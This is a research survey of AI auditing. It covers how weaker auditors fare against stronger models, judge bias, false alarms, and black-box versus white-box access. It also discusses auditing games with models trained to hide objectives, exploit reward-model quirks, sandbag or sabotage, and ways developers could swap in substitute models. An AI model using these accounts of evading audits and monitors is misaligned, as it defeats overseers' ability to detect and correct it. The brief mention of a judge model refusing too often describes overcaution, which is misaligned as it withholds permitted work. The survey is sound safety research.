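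The summaries came from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model converses with a target and a judge model scores the result. More evidence can make a weak auditor perform worse. Access to the summaries reduced the overall success rate to 30.9%, because the investigator spent its time on what Petri had flagged and asked fewer questions of its own.

AuditBench does not directly measure the effect of a capability gap between auditor and target. Its main results use only one investigator, and the targets derive from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that is probably no stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5. The results therefore show how hard it is to uncover what a model conceals even when the target is not more capable than the auditor. A stronger target is unlikely to be easier to audit.

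For the AISI report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the properties of AI systems that make oversight possible today are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. Summarising the report, Taylor (2026) gives the example of reasoning in readable text, and adds that models that recognise a test and change their behaviour already threaten some audits. Weaker auditors would probably lose the most if readable reasoning disappeared, because it takes little skill to understand a model that writes down what it intends to do.

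### Success rates at a stated gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* attempts to put a general number on the problem. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's expected success rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

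Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower succeeds about one time in eleven.

General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers used several ratings for each model. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Each model also had separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. The researchers then fitted curves relating general ability to skill at each game, and used them to predict how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

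| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

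A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in the debate game, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The debate result looks much better than the others, partly because of this difference.

These predictions are also optimistic because they allow a chain of overseers, in which the weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. They use whatever chain length works best. An auditor with a single local model has no chain and could not do better than these figures.

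In other respects, the predictions may be too pessimistic for most audits. A 400-point gap is large, since voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven, and the gap is probably smaller for an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. The prediction for Backdoor Code is also much worse than the results of the matches the researchers ran, in which even the strongest opponents succeeded barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

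The slopes of the curves may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, overseers gained from extra ability but opponents did not. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more than overseers did. If the same is true of real code, a weak auditor's disadvantage will grow as models improve, even if it stays equally far behind the frontier. Engels and colleagues accept that their backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

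### Judges that favour models like themselves

A strong auditor can also miss faults because it makes the same mistakes as the system it audits. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

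similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree 82% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. If they instead agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

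Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because good models and good judges both tend to answer correctly. After they corrected for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect of similarity was larger for small judges.

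In one case a large Qwen model, acting as the judge, ranked a small Qwen model above a more accurate large Llama model. It marked the small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the answers were known, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Shared mistakes are a particular worry when an auditor uses a model from the audited company, or an open-weight model that its developer distilled from the audited one. Choosing a different company's model helps less than it used to. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditing, averaged the verdicts of three open-weight judges from different developers after its first choice, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often. Averaging corrects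 fewer errors when the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

The same findings are somewhat encouraging for an auditor with a weaker model. If the strongest models increasingly share blind spots, a weaker model that behaves differently may catch something they all miss. Research on weak-to-strong generalization supports this. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform the weaker ones. They attributed this mainly to the weak answers drawing out knowledge the strong models already had.

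Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open-weight models on 15 tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy, the weaker but specially trained teachers scored 79.2%, and the students reached 82.5% after learning from them. Students improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, which suggests that the teachers also taught them things they did not know. The result is more useful for the original hope, that weak supervisors could train very strong models safely, than for auditing. A student can learn to avoid its teacher's mistakes during training, but no later step in an audit recovers a harmful record that the auditing model overlooked.

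### How false alarms use up the auditor's time

People usually check what an auditing model flags, but their time is limited. METR's investigators at OpenAI, whose AI analysts proved unreliable, had six days. False alarms can quickly use up that time.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records, of which 20 are harmful. A strong auditing model catches 90% of the harmful records and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it flags about 118 records, 18 of them harmful. A weak model catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, so it flags about 511 records, 12 of them harmful. The auditor's staff have time to check 100 flagged records, which they pick at random.

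| Auditing model | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Harmful records that people find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (catches 90%, 1% false alarms) | 18 | about 100 | about 15 |
| Weak (catches 60%, 5% false alarms) | 12 | about 499 | about 2 |
| Weak, with false alarms cut to 1% | 12 | about 100 | about 11 |
| Weak, with catches raised to 90% | 18 | about 499 | 3 or 4 |
| Weak, run twice, keeping only records flagged both times | about 7 | about 25 | about 7 |

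The weak model flags two-thirds as many harmful records as the strong one, but people reviewing its flags find only about a seventh as many as they do with the strong model. Most of the loss comes from false alarms. Reducing them to the strong model's level would raise the number of harmful records found from two to eleven, whereas flagging as many harmful records as the strong model does would add only one or two.

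The last row assumes that the two runs make unrelated mistakes. People would then have only about 32 flags to check and would find all seven harmful records among them. If the second run repeated the first run's mistakes exactly, it would not help. Two runs of one model probably fall somewhere in between, and two different models should do better. A model that ranks its flags by seriousness would also help, since people could check the most serious ones first.

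Real false-alarm rates can be far higher than 5%. After testing whether models could locate flaws, Priyanshu and colleagues gave them the same repositories with the flaws repaired. Antares-3B, the small specialised model that had nearly matched GPT-5.5, still reported faulty files in 97% of the repaired repositories. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that frontier models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe pieces of code, while a specialised model flagged 9.7%. That paper argues for specialised models, so its comparison deserves some caution. But even at 9.7%, an auditor checking 10,000 records would get nearly a thousand false alarms.

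Weaker models do not always raise more false alarms. In Priyanshu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 flagged 72% of the repaired repositories, while the weaker GLM-5.2 flagged 42%. The test counted every flag on repaired code as wrong, though some may have pointed to other, real flaws. Still, an auditor cannot assume that a stronger model raises fewer false alarms, and has to measure them separately, on records known to be harmless.

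The price of running a model is therefore a poor guide to the price of an audit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that a cheap model can lower the cost of reporting suspected flaws but raise the cost of checking them. It supports using open-weight models as first-pass filters, including on private code that its owner cannot send to an outside provider. It also recommends comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed standard of quality.

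False alarms take up much less of people's time when a machine can check them. About half of the reports from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 in the Windows test were invalid or duplicates, but the automated judge replayed the crashes and discarded most of the bad reports. Auditors can seldom check claims about company records so decisively. They can at least require the model to quote the lines behind each flag and have a simple program confirm that those lines exist, so that people have to judge only what the lines mean.

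## What auditors miss when they see only part of a system

A better auditing model does not make up for limited access to the system being audited. How much the missing access matters depends on what the auditor wants to find out, because the audited model's answers are sufficient evidence for some questions and almost useless for others.

### The case against black-box audits

The present debate goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had consisted mostly of querying them.

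The main objection to auditing with partial access is that nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and easily miss failures that only an unusual phrase sets off. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a model refused a request or a filter blocked it. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Asking a language model to explain its decision helps little, because the explanation often does not match how it reached the decision. A bad answer alone does not reveal its cause, which makes the fault hard to fix.

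An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. An auditor without the weights has to find such inputs by trial and error, which takes far more queries. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights. They also note that attacks developed on an open-weight model often work on a closed one, so an auditor without the closed model's weights can still get some of the advantage of having them.

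Internal signals can also provide stronger evidence than queries can that a model is unable to behave in a certain way. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Querying can turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. Showing that the model's internal signals do not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be much better evidence that it cannot tailor its answers to their politics. Methods for reading these signals are still imperfect.

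Auditors who can only query a model also cannot test how further training would change it. A few new examples can undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so an auditor who can train the model can find out what a thief could do with it.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, lets auditors find problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. An auditor who could only query the finished models would have had no direct way to find it.

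### Cathy O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose company audits algorithms, answered these arguments in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil mainly argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that the best evidence is how the system has treated them.

O'Neil rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess at relevant inputs. Her company uses all the historical data it can get on what happened to real people. If a health company's algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit only needs to show that. Finding the faulty component is the engineers' job, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems that were easy to fix. O'Neil regards most explanations of how an algorithm "thinks" as nonsense, and would not care how a system reasoned as long as it consistently passed a good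 set of discrimination tests.

This is a convincing account of how to audit a system that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as a hiring tool or a lending model. The harm from such a system lies in its outcomes, which auditors can measure better by examining thousands of past decisions than by studying the model's internal signals.

Judging a system by its past outcomes works much less well when there is no history to examine. A model awaiting release has not yet helped or harmed anyone, and a rare catastrophic failure may not appear in any record until it is too late. Past outcomes also cannot establish whether a company trained a model on data it says it never used. Casper and colleagues are right about questions like these, which are the main ones in audits of frontier models.

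The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since neither defends an audit in which the company offers only a query interface. O'Neil gets historical records of a system's decisions from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists, and those records are a form of outside-the-box evidence.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an audit gains from each increase in access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe produced a verdict from what the auditor was allowed to see, and the researchers scored the verdicts against known answers. They repeated this for many combinations of access, data and compute.

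The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Later levels added the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the number of parameters in the probe.

| Task | Systems audited | Data | Probe size in parameters | What helped most |
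|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | Four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

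The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This supports O'Neil, since a fairness gap can be measured from a model's outputs alone.

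In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they rated a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. On average across all data and compute budgets, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so the probes needed more than the answers to beat guessing, but were still unreliable with full access. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

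For the third task, the researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. They trained the probes on cases in which the model was instructed to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma, where probes scored 0.91 from the reply text alone, and 0.21 on Mistral, where they scored 0.78.

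### Level curves and exchange rates

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. Each curve joins the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, just as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. If *P*(*a*, *d*, *c*) is the best score a probe achieves with access *a*, data *d* and compute *c*, the level curve for 0.90 joins all the combinations for which *P* = 0.90.

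An exchange rate is how much of one resource makes up for losing another while quality stays the same. In lie detection, probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, and probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. So at about that level of quality, one hidden layer was worth at least 2,900 extra transcripts. If a company refuses to share that layer, an auditor could reasonably ask for thousands more transcripts instead.

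The number of extra queries or transcripts needed to make up for missing access varies, and sometimes no number is enough. Probes given both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98, a score that transcripts alone did not produce in the range tested. When a probe saw only yes-or-no answers and had to detect swapped answers, no number of queries made up for the missing access.

Audits of real systems would probably go worse than these curves suggest. For each combination of resources, the curves plot the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data. A real auditor can't pick the best run this way without knowing the right answers. The probes also did worse on unfamiliar types of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on others. On one type, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual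 one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new types slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned quirks of their training examples.

In this study, "compute" refers only to the compute used by probes. The largest probes had about 200,000 parameters, whereas even a small language model such as Llama-8B has thousands of times as many. A probe also does only one job and cannot read a company's documents, choose its next question or form a theory about what the company might be hiding. Goyal and colleagues did not vary the ability of a language model acting as the auditor, so their exchange rates do not show whether closing the capability gap would make up for an access gap.

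The study also gave auditors no access beyond internal signals, so it did not test what they would gain from training the model, reading its training data or seeing internal documents. The same procedure could measure all of these.

### A hidden objective

Auditing games test the effects of access more realistically. One team builds a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

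The fault concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues taught a model about roughly fifty supposed quirks in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

Three of the four human teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, but the team limited to an API did not.

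This is good evidence that access can decide the outcome of an audit, but only one team had to work through the API, and a different team might have done better. The game also does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests that both mattered. AI agents played the same game and won 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Their most important tools were for interpreting the model's internal signals and searching its training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may win less often elsewhere.

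Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two unusual prompting methods had occasionally exposed the original model's quirks. Making it write the user's next message revealed information about them in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an AI assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replica after it was trained to conceal its quirks.

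The researchers did find a lead in the replica's internal signals by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these signals into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model exploited a quirk, for example by adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the researchers did not know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

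### When more access does not help

In the AuditBench experiments on models with hidden behaviours, the AI investigator's three most successful tools were all black-box. This is the best evidence against assuming that white-box access always works better. All three tools used a helper model to write varied prompts, and even the weakest succeeded in about 52% of runs.

White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group of targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models best trained to conceal, the success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with the tools than with conversation alone. One tool adjusted a target's internal signals to make it more honest, but the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

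One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. In an easy version of this test, the investigator found it through conversation alone in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools. Another hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and none of the white-box tools helped the investigator find it.

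The best black-box tools required the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages, or remove the chat format. Ordinary chat services don't usually allow all of this, so these results don't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents may make better use of their tools. A weak auditing model may therefore get little from access that would be useful to a stronger one.

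The fault itself also affects what auditors miss. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about medical cases and had an AI auditor look for them. With black-box tools, the auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. All three white-box methods helped the auditor find biases about race, but one of them, which altered the model's internal signals, lowered its results on biases about age by 0.21.

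### Models that hide their abilities

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is sandbagging. This could make a dangerous model look safe, so it is a particular problem for audits before release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game that AISI ran to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability unless given a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, though two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

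The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that look for deception in a model's internal signals, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging on most of the tests.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but now wrongly cleared Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five.

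UK AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, including some that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed Cedar and made honest models look suspicious |
| Prompting for better performance | Black-box | Raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Black-box, with control of the chat format | No use |
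| Probes for deception | Internal signals | Flagged Cedar, but odd habits caused false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Internal signals | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Internal signals | Some suspicious features, but no clear way to avoid false alarms |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging and honest models alike |
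| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Ability to train the model | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, and sometimes improved honest models |
| Training on a different test | Ability to train the model | Worked on Cedar, but not on Oak, which sandbagged on only one test |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ability to train the model | No use |

The black-box methods did worst, in large part because of false alarms. One honest model was a copy of a small model, padded to look bigger, and the blue team found its mistakes suspicious. An AI agent that read another honest model's transcripts suspected that the model's score of 49.9% had been carefully calibrated, because it was so close to half.

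The deception probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar. The blue team didn't rely on them because it had no good way to confirm that they were measuring deception.

Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but it would probably have caught Oak as well, since later analysis found that it raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. A developer can let outsiders use this method without handing over the weights, by letting them train the model through an API. The method requires a correct answer to train on, and the blue team took its examples from a stronger Claude model. An auditor with only weaker models might need human experts to write them.

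The rules made the game harder for black-box methods, because the red team could train its models to defeat the kinds of black-box checks it expected but could not train them against white-box detectors. A developer that wanted to deceive auditors would face no such restriction. In an easier practice game, with simpler sandbaggers and no distracting habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, so the results cannot give reliable detection rates for any method.

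Detection is much easier when models have not learned to conceal anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

### When the developer controls the answers

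An auditor who works through a developer's interface has to assume that it gives access to the same model that customers use. The developer could exploit this by giving the auditor better answers than customers get, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single query interface cannot detect a developer that consistently hides a failing model behind a substitute. The developer knows the audit's queries and what the auditor is measuring. If its real model would pass, it sends that model's answers. Otherwise, it sends answers from a substitute that would pass. The substitute's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another, so the audit can certify the interface even when the real model would fail.

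More queries don't solve the problem, because the substitute answers those too. They give the auditor a more precise measurement of the wrong model.

A developer may not need a substitute model, since changing a few answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model 1,000 applications, 900 from one group and 100 from another. The model approves 60% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller. Changing ten of the smaller group's refusals to approvals, 1% of all the answers, makes the approval rates equal. With 10,000 applications in the same proportions, the developer would have to change 100 answers, still 1%, and software could do it automatically.

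*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this kind of manipulation and finds that it is easiest when one group in the audit is small. One defence is for the auditor to include queries whose true answers it has already obtained elsewhere, for example from the company's public service. If the developer alters *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor recognises an altered answer to one of these known queries with probability *q*, then the chance of catching the developer with *k* known queries is

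1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

In the lending example, if the auditor always recognises an altered answer, 50 known queries give about a 39% chance of catching the developer and 300 give about 95%. Adding ordinary queries doesn't change these chances if the developer alters the same share of answers. Independent knowledge of what the answers should be does help the auditor.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) generalises this idea. An auditor who knows roughly what truthful answers would look like can estimate how likely it is that someone has altered the answers it received. The paper also notes that manipulation is easier when the developer receives all the queries at once, so sending them gradually is better. Making audit queries indistinguishable from ordinary traffic also helps, because the developer would then have to mislead its customers as well.

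O'Neil's historical records are open to a similar trick. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists biased samples among the known ways to fake fairness, alongside fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions. It adds that most defences assume an honest auditor and fail if the developer and auditor collude.

This research mostly concerns simple classifiers, and it shows that manipulation is possible without showing that AI developers practise it. But some of the defences would be harder to use on an unreleased frontier model, because it has no public service to compare against and no ordinary traffic to hide the audit's queries in. The auditor may also have little idea what a truthful set of answers from a model with new abilities would look like.

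Access to internal signals helps auditors detect only some forms of manipulation. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the developer used the real model but gave it a different input, so the hidden layers sometimes failed to match the auditor's query. If the developer instead ran a substitute model on the correct input, the query, hidden layers and answer would all match. To detect the substitution, the auditor would need proof of which model was running.

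## Structured access and what the law requires

A developer can let outsiders examine much of a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access* and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, set up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls limit what the user can do with the system and stop the user from getting around those limits by modifying the system or building another one like it.

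Structured access lets people use a model remotely without giving them its file. They cannot copy the model, alter it or pass it on, and the developer can change the rules or end the access at any time.

Open release gives everyone the model file. Giving it only to selected people is not much safer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Holding back part of the file doesn't work well either. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces its text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane points out that users could either find substitute code online and have the full chatbot, or get no text from it at all.

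A public API is a simple form of structured access, and Shevlane's main early example is OpenAI's API for GPT-3. But companies design public APIs for customers, who have little use for a model's internal signals. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed a separate "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would show them which model they were using, how the developer had trained it, and the probabilities behind each word. It would also keep old versions available so that others could repeat their experiments, and allow further training.

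Bucknall and Trager based this list on a literature review and interviews with researchers. Evaluators could do much of their work with queries alone. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, needed almost everything, and they disagreed about whether an interface could provide it safely. One thought an outsider could map where a model processes a piece of information without seeing the underlying numbers. Another said any such map would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

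### What a research interface can offer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the uses and risks of each form of access.

| What the interface provides | What an auditor can test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | The most harm the model could do if its refusals and filters failed | Direct help with a crime, such as a cyberattack, for a dishonest evaluator or a thief with the evaluator's password |
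| Raw chains of thought | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or something more worrying | Reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Word probabilities | How likely a rare behaviour is, with far fewer queries | The model's size and parts of its architecture |
| Safety-filter scores | Which filter blocked a request, and how narrowly | Ways around the filter |
| Activations (the model's internal signals) | Whether the signals suggest deception or deliberate underperformance | Architecture, and help in reconstructing parts of the model |
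| Fine-tuning (further training) by request | Whether a little training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals | The training examples and methods that defeated the safeguards |

Word probabilities illustrate both the benefit and the risk. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, so an auditor who can see only finished answers needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An auditor who can see word probabilities can calculate the 1-in-100,000 figure almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive words. This works only for wording the auditor has thought of in advance.

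The same numbers can expose the model's design. In the last step of its calculation, a language model combines an internal list of *h* numbers, using fixed weights, into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they are all mixtures of the same *h* numbers. After collecting slightly more than *h* complete sets of scores, an outsider will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones, and can work out *h*, the model's internal width. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Nicholas Carlini and others exploited log-probabilities in this way. A developer can make this harder by returning fewer probabilities per query, but each query then also gives the auditor less information.

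Activations are more sensitive, and Shevlane suggests a way to study them without exposing them. The auditor writes a program to analyze them, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results. Bucknall and Trager describe a similar proposal from OpenMined, in which auditors first write and debug their code on mock data. However, the developer sees the auditor's test and could run it on a different model, unless the interface runs inside an enclave.

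An auditing model works by trying something, reading the result and trying something else, perhaps hundreds of times. If an employee has to approve every program, the model will spend most of a short audit waiting.

Fine-tuning by request is probably the most valuable item for detecting sandbagging, given how well it worked in AISI's auditing game.

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of seven types of access, using workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They judged permission to alter a model's internals the most dangerous, since an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety training. They rated queries and evaluation results the least risky overall, but still considered queries a high risk for finding ways past safeguards. The ratings are informed opinion, and the researchers call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported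 the project.

### Grading the access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. They combine the three into levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safeguards; chains of thought; filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
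| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter scores, control over how the model picks words | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 working days | How far a determined user could push the model, with more reliable estimates |
| AL3 | All internal signals, training with the auditor's own objective, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for staff access | More than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do, and whether the company's reported safety results are right |

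Auditors need information about the model, access to its internals, and time, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. A complete description of the training data will rarely reveal a backdoor that shows up only in the model's internal signals, and an auditor with a week cannot properly use either the description or the signals. Time was often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

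In January 2026, they considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. At that time, no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box access on a closed model.

The labels are not yet stable enough to use in a contract without definitions. Hurel and colleagues borrowed the three levels but moved raw chains of thought from AL1 to AL2, so a developer that promised "AL1 access" could withhold raw chains of thought and still claim to have kept its promise.

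Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence the public can have in the result. Their AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company, and each higher level relies less on the company's honesty.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few internal documents, some interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
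| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
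| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

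Audits at the lower levels may not catch a company that substitutes a different model for testing. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for which model is answering. At AAL-2, the auditor uses statistical signatures to check that the tested model matches the one customers use, but still assumes the company is not actively trying to deceive. Only the two highest levels are designed to detect active deception.

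Neither scheme grades the auditor's own tools. Charnock and colleagues' levels cover what the developer provides, but not the tools the evaluator uses to examine it. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to have enough computing power, good tools for searching logs and technical help from the company, but no assurance level requires an auditing model of any particular ability.

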